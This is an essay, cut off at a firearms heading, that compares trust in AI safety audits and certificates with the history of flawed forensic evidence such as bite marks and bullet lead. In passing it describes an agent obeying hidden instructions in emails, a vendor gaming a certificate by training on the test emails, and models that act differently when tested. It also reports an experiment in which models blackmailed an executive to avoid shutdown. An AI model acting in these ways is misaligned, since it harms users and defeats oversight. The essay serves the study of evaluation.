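# How AI safety certificates could be trusted too much: the evidence from forensic science

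## What an AI safety certificate says and who relies on it

An AI safety certificate is a public statement by an issuer that an AI system, or the organisation that builds it, has met a standard. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have so far mostly tested their own systems and published their own accounts of the results. But in 2026, six large American companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors, and Illinois passed a law that will make yearly audits compulsory. Most people who act on an audit's result will see it in a short form, such as a logo on a web page or a line in a contract, and will not repeat the work behind it. These people are called *relying parties*, and they are usually buyers, insurers or regulators.

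Jurors are relying parties too. When an expert testifies that a fingerprint from a crime scene belongs to the defendant, they cannot redo the comparison. American courts have about a century of experience with such testimony, and some of the results have been bad. By 2019 the National Registry of Exonerations had listed about 2,400 wrongly convicted people whom American courts had exonerated since 1989. False or misleading forensic science had played a part in almost a quarter of the cases.

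*Unwarranted trust* is trust greater than the evidence behind a finding or certificate supports. Heavy trust can therefore be warranted, as it mostly is for DNA profiling, while even mild trust in a worthless method is too much. Whether AI certificates could attract unwarranted trust depends first on what they certify.

### Evaluation, audit, certificate, accreditation

An imaginary company sells an AI agent that pays invoices. The agent reads a customer's incoming email, finds the invoices and sends the money. The obvious danger is that an email will contain hidden instructions to pay somebody else and the agent will obey them.

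An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Here an evaluator sends the agent 400 emails with hidden instructions, and the agent obeys the instructions in 8 of them, a failure rate of 2%. The evaluation's *scope* is the set of conditions it tested: the March version of the agent, emails in English, the spam filter switched on, and attacks that two people wrote in an afternoon. The failure rate could be quite different under other conditions.

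In an *audit*, an outside party checks a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria. Suppose the company's policy is to release no version that fails more than 5% of these attacks. The auditor reads the test records, asks staff whether anyone overrode the rule, and perhaps reruns a sample of the tests. The company can pass this audit even if the 400 emails were a weak test.

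Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use these terms a little differently. They use "evaluation" to cover measurements of organisations as well, and "verification" to mean confirming one specific claim. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work by outsiders with deep access to non-public information, and they wrote that it did not yet exist in this full sense. One of the closest examples they found was a review by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, of Anthropic's report assessing the risk of sabotage by its own AI. They place that review at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which is also the highest level that current practice reaches.

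METR produced a written review. A *certificate* goes further, because an issuer publicly declares that the invoice agent met Standard X. The company puts the *badge*, the certificate's short visible form, on its sales page. *Accreditation* is a higher body's approval of the audit firm as competent to audit against Standard X, based on the firm's staff, methods and records. The accreditor does not examine the agent. A buyer who reads "certified by an accredited auditor" therefore learns that the agent was declared to meet Standard X and that the firm was approved to audit against it, but does not learn about the 2%. A *false pass* occurs when an agent gets its certificate despite having the very weakness that the tests should have caught.

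### From test log to purchase form

| Stage | What the reader has | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | 400 attacks and the agent's response to each | Whatever nobody tried, such as other languages or patient attackers |
| Full audit report | 2% failures against a 5% limit, the version, the settings, the auditor's doubts | The individual attacks, and how much money each of the 8 would have cost |
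| Published summary | "Met the criteria for resistance to hidden instructions" | The failure rate, the limit, any redacted passages |
| Badge | A logo and the name of the standard | The version, the settings, the risks that the auditor left out |
| Buyer's purchase form | "Safety certified: yes" | The name of the standard |

Some of this loss is deliberate and sensible. Publishing the eight emails that fooled the agent would show others how to rob the company's customers. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summarised or redacted versions to everyone else.

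Each step removes more of the qualifications but keeps the favourable verdict. A pass mark makes this worse, because an agent that failed 4.9% of the attacks would carry the same logo as one that failed 0.1%.

An AI safety certificate can become outdated because developers constantly change models, filters and settings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to specify the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it is based on, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of these changes materially. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

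Even the first link is weak at present. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, developers' published reports on new models often left out how outside evaluators had worked, and sometimes who they were. (Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that carry out or sell such checks, METR among them, so they have an interest in there being more of the work. Their picture of the trade is hardly flattering, though.)

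### The schemes in force or on the way

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the most prominent new scheme, a two-page voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The accord involves no certificate. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave; an internal team checks that the controls work; an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks that they work; and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

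The deadlines came on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

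The companies hire the auditors, so presumably they pay them. A signatory could truthfully advertise in January that it has an external safety auditor, before that auditor has found anything. Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are working, but in the December statement the companies hire one "to monitor model safety", which is a broader promise. It is also hard to say who counts as independent.

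Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

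Illinois SB 315 requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the auditor evaluates whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls and governance, and identifies material deviations from the statute. The statute centres on a safety framework that the developer writes for itself, which is why NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

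The framework cannot be empty. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly lists topics for the framework, including the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company, and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. But the developer sets that threshold itself, and it looks easier to pass by keeping to a modest framework than by keeping to an ambitious one.

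The developer hires and pays the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few such standards may exist for frontier AI, since Brundage and colleagues found no set of audit criteria that was universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. According to Cooley, the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a short summary and a redacted copy, and to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may then fairly claim only that an auditor found substantial compliance with an Illinois statute, though the shorter claim "independently audited for safety" will sound much the same to a customer.

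Other states have focused first on the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* covers two California measures from 2026. AB 1405 sets up a state registry and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits, while SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing. New York included an audit requirement in its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, but dropped it during negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

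ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI. It covers the organisation's *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews it uses to run its AI work. The organisation pays a certification body to audit this system. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. No model has to pass a test. In principle, the invoice company could hold the certificate while its agent obeyed half the hidden instructions, provided the company had assessed that risk and accepted it by its own procedure. Under the international rules for certification bodies, a certified organisation may not put the mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. Software has no packaging to mark, but a logo at the foot of a product's web page comes very close to breaking this rule.

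AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying the product. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up with an insurance business, wrote it for AI agents, and certification involves technical tests of the agent as well as a review of the vendor's policies. It complements a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and related matters, either at one date or over a period of months. SOC 2 covers how the company handles systems and data, whereas AIUC-1 covers how the agent behaves. The vendor pays for both, and may then claim that its agent met AIUC-1 within the scope of the tests and that an accountant reported on its controls. Sales copy commonly uses the phrase "SOC 2 certified", although the report is an opinion and not a certification. The benefits can extend to insurance, and Brundage and colleagues cite the AI Underwriting Company's standard as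 an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models.

The European Union's version is *conformity assessment*. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must establish before sale that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the uses on the Act's list, the provider makes this check itself. For some biometric systems, and for AI inside products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, the provider pays an outside organisation called a "notified body" to assess the system. In both cases the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The mark can therefore appear on a system that only its provider has checked. An identification number after the mark shows that a notified body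 took part.

The Act as passed in 2024 set its rules to start applying on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Comparison methods and the courts

The forensic half of the subject concerns *comparison methods*, in which an examiner compares a trace from a crime scene with a sample of known origin and judges whether they share a source. Fingerprint examiners compare the ridges of the skin. Firearms examiners compare the scratches that a gun barrel leaves on a bullet with those on a test shot from the suspect's gun. Hair examiners compared colour and structure under a microscope, and dentists tried to match wounds to moulds of a suspect's teeth.

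The examiner may conclude that the samples share a source (an *identification*), conclude that they do not (an *elimination*), or call the result *inconclusive*. A *false identification*, in which the samples came from different sources, can put an innocent person in prison. In a *false elimination*, the samples came from the same source.

Many forensic techniques began in the late nineteenth century as aids to detectives, who used them to find leads and could check those leads by other means. In the early twentieth century, prosecutors began using the techniques in court, where the examiner's conclusion became evidence of guilt.

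In an American trial, the judge decides whether the jury hears an expert. For most of the last century, the test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit evidence from an early lie detector. The court held that a method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". How strict this test is depends on who counts as part of the field. Courts came to count a method's own practitioners, and since nearly all fingerprint examiners were ready to testify that fingerprint examination was reliable, the test was easy to meet.

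The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. Under *Daubert*, the judge must consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive. About 38 states have since adopted all or most of this approach. *Daubert* has had more effect in civil suits, where rich companies hire experts to attack each other's experts, than in criminal trials, where most defendants are poor and their lawyers often know little about forensic science.

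AI certificates usually go through no such screening. Buyers see whatever badge the vendor displays, unless a regulator or accreditor has already asked the *Daubert* questions.

### The argument in four premises

The worry that certificates could go the way of forensic testimony comes down to four claims.

1. Relying parties read a certificate as a claim about safety.
2. Their trust exceeds what the checks can show.
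3. That excess rewards gaming, meaning ways of gaining or keeping a certificate that do not make the system safer.
4. Correction comes late.

The first two claims together describe unwarranted trust. The other two explain why that trust would do harm and why the harm would last. Any of the four could be false for AI even if all of them held for forensic science.

There is plenty of evidence that issuers and developers hope certificates will increase confidence in AI safety. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying the accord should give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend". Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on such audits, tells them that external verification increases confidence in model safety among regulators, customers, investors and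 the public. Neither statement shows how buyers interpret a certificate. A purchasing officer may only record that a product has one and draw no conclusion about safety, in which case that officer would not be trusting the certificate too much.

The second premise compares how reliable the checks are with how much people trust them, and both need to be measured. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Most outside evaluators are also limited to *output-only testing*, judging a model by its responses without looking inside it. As for trust, Brundage and colleagues point to an old problem in financial auditing called the "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud,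 although auditors have a much narrower mandate. It seems likely that the same gap will open for AI, but confirming this would require testing what relying parties believe.

The invoice company could game the certificate by training its agent on the 400 test emails. Failures on the test would fall to zero and the company would keep its certificate, but the agent would be no better against emails outside the test. If customers pay for the certificate and can't see the difference, gaming earns as much as a real repair and costs less. Brundage and colleagues expect rigorous audits to have the opposite effect, by making safety visible enough for competition to reward it, and they want criteria that resist gaming. Which effect is stronger depends on how well passing the check measures safety, so the third premise is weakest where the checks are best.

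The fourth is about how errors come to light. A juror never finds out that a fingerprint conclusion was wrong unless independent evidence turns up. For many prisoners that evidence came from DNA testing, which arrived in the late 1980s, sometimes years after the trial. AI has some advantages, since developers can keep logs, rerun a failed case and repair a product in an afternoon, and people notice stolen payments. But nobody may complain about a rare or hidden failure, and an Illinois audit happens only once a year. By the time anyone traces a loss to a false pass, the company may have replaced the version that the auditor examined.

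## Whether the method has been shown to work

The invoice agent's 2% failure rate matters only if agents that do badly on the 400 test emails also do badly against real thieves. An evaluator can run the test perfectly without knowing whether that is true. Forensic examiners were in much the same position for decades. The clearest account of the evidence they lacked comes from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers whom President Obama asked in 2015 how to strengthen forensic science.

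### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) assesses a method separately from its use in a particular case. A method has *foundational validity* if empirical studies show it to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate", at measured levels that suit its intended use. Repeatable means the same examiner gets the same result again, and reproducible means other examiners get it too. *Validity as applied* means that "the method has been reliably applied in practice". To establish this, PCAST requires proof that the examiner can apply the method reliably and did so in the case at hand. The examiner must also claim no more for a match than the studies support.

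A laboratory can check an objective method, such as routine DNA profiling, one step at a time, but most comparison methods depend on an examiner's judgement. For these, PCAST requires black-box studies, which test examiners on samples for which the researchers know the correct answer. The samples should resemble real casework, the organisers should have no stake in the outcome, and separate groups should reach similar results.

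Experience cannot replace such studies, because nobody tells examiners the right answer at the end of a case. An examiner could repeat one mistake for thirty years and count every instance as a success. In an Australian study that PCAST cites, 15 forensic dentists looked at six injuries, and the most experienced tended to disagree most about whether they were bite marks. Examiners can be trained in a method whether or not it works. Professional bodies can certify examiners and accredit laboratories without ever testing the method, and PCAST notes that pseudosciences have such arrangements too. A method may have been used in court for a long time only because judges followed earlier rulings.

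Many forensic organisations objected that a discipline could establish validity in other ways. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that none had named one. Some organisations had compared forensic science to medicine, where doctors often act on experience alone. PCAST answered that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, while the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. AI certificates fall somewhere between the two, because the buyer chooses the product but a customer who loses money to a thief may have had no say in that choice.

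The National Academy of Sciences had already raised the alarm in 2009. According to Judicature, a journal for judges, its report concluded that in many forensic disciplines hardly any rigorous research had tested the basic premises. PCAST stresses another of the report's findings, that the failures were systemic and that a few rogue analysts could not account for them. Its own verdicts on seven methods, as of January 2017, were mixed:

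| Method | Foundationally valid? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Yes | Laboratories have tested each step and can calculate the chance of a coincidental match |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Within limits | Studies supported some software for three-person mixtures if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA |
| Fingerprints | Yes | Black-box studies existed, though they found more errors than many jurors would expect |
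| Firearms | Not yet | Only one study had a suitable design |
| Matching a shoeprint to one particular shoe | No | No suitable studies |
| Microscopic hair comparison | No | No studies established how reliable it was |
| Bite marks | No | Studies found high error rates, and examiners disagreed on what was a bite |

On the day PCAST published its report, the Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked numerous suitable studies. PCAST invited the department to name them and reviewed more than 400 papers that other respondents had cited. In December 2016, the department said it had none to add.

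### Bite marks

A judge sitting without a jury convicted Walter Marx of voluntary manslaughter after three dentists testified that his teeth had made what appeared to be a bite mark on the nose of Lovey Benovsky, an elderly Californian strangled in February 1974. Marx had spent weeks in jail for refusing to let a dentist take casts of his teeth, and Benovsky had been buried by the time he agreed. Investigators exhumed her body and took an impression of the wound seven weeks after her death.

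In *People v. Marx* (1975), the California Court of Appeal upheld the verdict, although it accepted that there was "no established science of identifying persons from bite marks" and no record of systematic experiments. The *Frye* test of general acceptance should have been a serious obstacle, but the court decided that *Frye* was aimed at evidence such as lie detector results, which a juror has to take on faith. In *Marx*, the judge could compare the casts, photographs and X-rays for himself.

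But seeing that two shapes agree does not tell us how many other people's teeth would have fitted equally well. A federal judge made the same point about DNA in 1991, saying that without a probability, jurors cannot tell whether a matching pattern is as common as a portrait with two eyes or "as unique as the Mona Lisa".

The *Marx* ruling was fairly cautious. The trial judge had said that the bite alone might have left a reasonable doubt, and one of the three dentists had refused to give firm opinions on earlier bite marks. But later courts treated the case as a precedent. McGill University quotes a 2016 paper which argues that the courts convinced the dentists that they could identify a biter, not the other way around. In an Illinois case a year after *Marx*, two dentists testified that the defendant had made the mark and three that he had not (AAFS, 2005). Ted Bundy's murder trial in 1979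 made the technique famous.

Bitemark analysis rests on three assumptions: that front teeth differ enough to tell people apart, that skin records the differences, and that examiners can read them. Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Bitemark Analysis*, reviewed more than 400 sources for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found that the data supported none of these assumptions. NIST (2023) reported only minor changes in the final version.

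The claim that teeth are unique relied on a 1984 paper about 397 bites in wax. The researchers measured 12 features of each bite and assumed that the features varied independently, which let them multiply the probabilities. They calculated a chance of less than one in six trillion that two bites would agree. However, teeth share a jaw, so the position of one affects its neighbours. When other researchers scanned 344 sets of teeth, they found 32 five-tooth matches, although under the 1984 model the chance of finding even one was less than one in a million.

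Skin stretches and swells, so the same teeth can leave different marks. In a 1975 experiment with pig skin, two examiners attributed 28% of fresh bites and 84% of day-old bites to the wrong person. It is also hard to tell whether an injury is a bite at all. The American Board of Forensic Odontology showed its own certified examiners 100 photographs of injuries and asked whether each gave enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite. The 38 examiners who finished all gave the same answer in only 4 cases.

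The pig-skin results appeared in the same year as the *Marx* appeal, so courts could have known of the problem from the start. Nearly half a century later, no American court had ruled bite-mark evidence inadmissible, according to *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again* (Morgan, 2024).

### Bullet lead

From the 1960s until 2005, FBI examiners measured the amounts of various elements in a crime-scene bullet and in a suspect's unused cartridges. If the amounts agreed, they inferred that the bullets came from the same box. The chemistry was sound, which presumably helped the technique in court.

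The inference assumed that each batch of molten lead had one composition throughout, that no two batches shared a composition, and that bullets from different batches did not mix during manufacture or shipping. The National Research Council examined these assumptions in 2004 at the FBI's request. According to PCAST's summary of its report, one uniform volume of lead could yield from 12,000 to more than 35 million bullets, and there was no assurance that its composition was unique. A match therefore showed only that two bullets could have had the same source. The FBI stopped using the technique in 2005 but insisted that it still supported the underlying science.

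This may be the more useful of the two histories for AI auditors. "The agent obeyed 8 of 400 emails" is also an accurate measurement whose meaning depends on a link to the outside world that someone must test separately.

### How DNA exposed the errors

A second bite-mark examiner's agreement with the first is weak evidence that the method works, because both rely on the same assumptions. DNA profiling offered an independent check, since it rests on different principles and laboratories could run it on evidence left over from old trials. By 2016 it had cleared 342 convicted people, 20 of whom had been sentenced to death, and had identified 147 of the real perpetrators. It also contradicted 11% of a set of hair matches that FBI examiners had made under the microscope.

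William Richards went to prison for murdering his wife after a dentist linked a mark on her body to his teeth. The dentist later recanted, and DNA from the crime scene matched an unknown man. One judge wanted to overturn the conviction, but higher courts disagreed, and Richards was still in prison when The Intercept (2015) described the case. The California Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2016.

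DNA testing can check only cases with testable biological material. Exonerations also do not give an error rate for the older methods, because the reopened cases are not a random sample.

DNA profiling also started badly. In the late 1980s people called it infallible, even though laboratories had no consistent rule for declaring a match. In a 1989 New York murder case, the independent experts for both sides agreed that the DNA evidence was unreliable, and the judge excluded it after a 15-week hearing. Scientists then worked out better procedures, helped by the many molecular biologists who used DNA outside the courts and had no stake in the verdicts. A weak method can therefore become a strong one if people outside the field can test it and judges are willing to exclude it until it improves.

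### What would validate an AI evaluation

For AI, validity as applied is easier to establish than foundational validity. An auditor can confirm that the evaluator tested the right version with the right settings and scored the answers correctly. The Illinois audits, which compare developers with their own frameworks, will mostly be checks of this kind. To establish foundational validity, someone must show that the evaluation catches systems that have the dangerous capability or tendency, and must measure how often it gives a false pass. That requires systems in which researchers already know whether the capability or tendency is present.

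One way to test whether a safety evaluation works is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether evaluators find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and set four teams to investigate it without telling them what the aim was. Three teams found it. The fourth, the only one without access to the model's internals or training data, did not. The exercise resembles what PCAST asked for, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate an error rate, and a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. No evaluation of a dangerous capability or tendency appears to have met PCAST's full standard.

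Known answers are much easier to get for *watermarks*, statistical patterns that a language model puts into its text so that software can later recognise the text as machine-made. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026), Tamim and Khan judged three watermarking methods by the *Daubert* factors and by NIST's guidance on digital evidence. They generated 30 watermarked texts with each method. The detectors missed 70% of the texts for KGW, 83% for Unigram and 80% for an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text. A small language model then paraphrased the texts. Among paraphrases of texts that the detectors had caught, all of those for KGW and Unigram lost their watermark, as did 98.3% of those for SynthID. The SynthID detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of human writing that carried no watermark. All three methods passed on testability and peer review but failed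 on known error rate and controlling standards.

The figures probably make watermarks look worse than they are. Each text was only 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. If half the vocabulary is on KGW's favoured list, its detector flags a 50-token text only if at least 40 tokens (80%) are favoured, but flags a 200-token text if at least 129 (64.5%) are. The paraphrasing results also come from the few texts that the detectors caught before paraphrasing, nine for KGW and five for Unigram. Tamim and Khan did not test Google's production system.

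Their scorecard awarded up to 60 points across 12 criteria, including documentation and efficiency. Unigram missed the most watermarks but scored exactly 40 and so qualified as "conditionally" ready for court, which should worry anyone designing a certificate.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to validate, as an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, because it did poorly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the clarity of the argument and the decision to publish the tests. They judged that the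 results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use.

They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had hidden anything.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) concluded, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds. A model that completes a dangerous task can do at least that much, but one that fails may just have been asked in the wrong way. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in a security test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and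 a better procedure, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A certificate based on the 5% result would have badly understated what the model could do.

Work from 2026 has made the argument more exact. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains wording that makes the invoice agent obey a thief. If ε is that proportion and an evaluator tests *m* randomly chosen emails, the chance of missing the wording is (1 − ε)^*m*. An evaluator who tests 400 emails has a 4% chance of encountering it, and would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

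*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies this arithmetic to black-box tests, which examine only a model's outputs. Let δ be how often the trigger occurs in real use, and *L* the extra harm it causes. When *m*ε is small, any estimate of risk from randomly chosen tests can be wrong on average by at least (5/24)δ*L*, roughly a fifth of the hidden risk. The error is largest for triggers that are common in use but rare in the test set. The problem remains even if testers choose each question based on earlier answers.

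*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) finds a similar limit by a different argument. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. Testing the model harder does not help, although an evaluator that can draw finer distinctions might. An upper bound on a model's ability based only on its behaviour therefore assumes that the model is cooperating, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

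*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends giving evaluators access to versions of a model without refusals or safety filters, so that they can better estimate the most it can do. Examining a model's internals could in principle provide an independent check on such tests, as DNA did for other forensic methods, because it relies on evidence other than the model's answers. But according to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough to evaluate safety rigorously from them.

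### The dispute over scheming tests

Evaluations can also overstate danger. *Scheming* is when an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers do not want. Researchers test for it by placing models in invented situations and watching for misbehaviour. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. It compared them to studies from the 1970s in which excited researchers overinterpreted chimpanzees' use of sign language.

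Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the argument that followed. Much of it was about an Anthropic experiment in which models read a fictional executive's emails, learned that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and in some cases tried to blackmail him. The researchers had removed the harmless options until blackmail was the most effective one left. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. Others pointed out, as the institute itself had, that the criticisms did not apply to every study. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, replied that a safety test should establish how likely a behaviour is, what makes it likelier, and what mechanism produces it.

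The blackmail experiment proves that the behaviour can occur, but a buyer wants to know how often an agent will misbehave at work, so a certificate needs Orallo's kind of answer. The same article mentions a review of 445 AI evaluations, most of them unrelated to scheming, which found that papers often left their concepts undefined and claimed more than their evidence supported.

### When evaluations do predict performance

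Even Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. They also accept that evaluators can, in principle, judge the risk of misuse without a true upper bound on a model's abilities, as long as they are better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. But Barnett and Thiergart doubted that evaluators in 2024 were good enough.

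By 2025, Orallo and a group of psychologists had adapted methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. Transformer reports that these methods predict models' performance on a wide variety of tasks, rather than on a single test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, says methods that examine only a model's outputs perform well empirically, though they cannot explain why a safeguard failed. This is reasonable evidence that tests can forecast what a model will be able to do, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast how often a released system will cause harm.

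If the invoice company tests the agent on a random sample of last month's mail, it can estimate how often the agent will misread an ordinary invoice next month, as long as neither the agent nor the mail changes much. The sample is a poor guide to how often thieves will fool the agent, because they keep trying different emails until one works.

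## Error rates and how they can mislead

The invoice agent's 2% failure rate measures how often the agent fails. The safety check has its own error rate, which is how often it would pass a dangerous agent. Researchers have tried to measure the equivalent rate for forensic examiners, but it is easy to get wrong. A single set of answers from firearms examiners gives an error rate of 1% or 35%, depending on what counts as an error.

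### How a black-box study is run

In a "black-box" study, researchers create samples whose source they know, for example by firing cartridges from numbered pistols. They send working examiners sets of samples to compare, some from one source and some from two. The examiners know they are taking part in a study but not which samples match. The study is called black-box because the researchers check only whether the answers are correct, not how the examiners reached them.

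The false-identification rate is the number of false identifications divided by the number of different-source comparisons. The false-elimination rate is the number of false eliminations divided by the number of same-source comparisons.

Small choices in a study's design can hide errors. In several older firearms studies, examiners received a batch of fired bullets or cartridge cases along with test shots from every gun that could have fired them. They could score perfectly by picking the closest test shot. In a real case the suspect's gun may not have fired the bullet, so the closest match can be wrong. The director of the US Defense Forensic Science Center compared such studies to a Sudoku, where early answers help to fill in the rest. Across four of them, PCAST counted 2 false identifications in more than 10,000 answers. When researchers in Miami left out the test shots from the right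 gun for some samples, examiners made 4 false identifications in 192 conclusive answers on those samples, a rate about 100 times as high.

### Fingerprints

Bradford Ulery and colleagues, at the research organisation Noblis and the FBI, published the first large black-box study of fingerprints in 2011. The FBI had misidentified a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and the study was part of its response. Each of 169 examiners looked at about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes, so that pairs from different fingers would be hard to tell apart.

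The examiners made 6 false identifications in 3,628 conclusive different-source comparisons, a rate of 0.17%. With so few errors, chance affects the rate a good deal, so PCAST prefers to quote a 95% upper bound, which here is 0.33%, or 1 in 306. If the true rate were higher than that, a study of this size would produce six or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

About seven months later, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 of the examiners some of the same pairs again (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their eliminations, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. They repeated none of the false identifications they were retested on, which suggests that those were lapses rather than settled misjudgements, but they did repeat about 30% of their false eliminations.

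The other study that PCAST accepted found a much higher error rate. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) tested 109 examiners for the Miami-Dade police. The examiners compared each unknown print with the fingers and palms of three people, which is closer to real casework than comparing a single pair of prints. The study reported 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 4.2%. PCAST put the upper bound at 5.4%, or 1 in 18.

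The rate of 42 errors in 995 looks less alarming once the errors are sorted by type. According to Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann (2018), in *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination*, the examiner named the right person but the wrong finger in 35 of the 42 cases, and the wrong person in only seven. The total of 995 is also a poor denominator. In 39 of the 42 cases the true source was among the three people compared, yet the total leaves out almost all the other comparisons of that kind. Ausdemore and colleagues discuss alternatives that put the rate at 0.9% or 1.1%. The comparisons that match an innocent suspect's situation are those where the true source was not among the three people. In those, examiners made 3 false identifications in 956 conclusive answers, about 0.3%.

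PCAST knew about the 35 cases and calculated a bound of 1 in 73 without them. It kept the higher figure of 1 in 18 because researchers should not remove errors after seeing the results, and because the Miami-Dade team could not prove that examiners had recorded the wrong fingers by clerical mistake. The rule against removing errors is sound, but 1 in 18 is still probably far too high an estimate of how often examiners would accuse an innocent person.

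The bounds are less reliable than they look because the usual formula treats every answer as independent, although the same examiners and prints recur throughout a study. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, reanalysed the 2011 data with a method that allows for this repetition. Their average rates mostly agreed with the published ones, but the ranges around them were much wider.

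### Firearms

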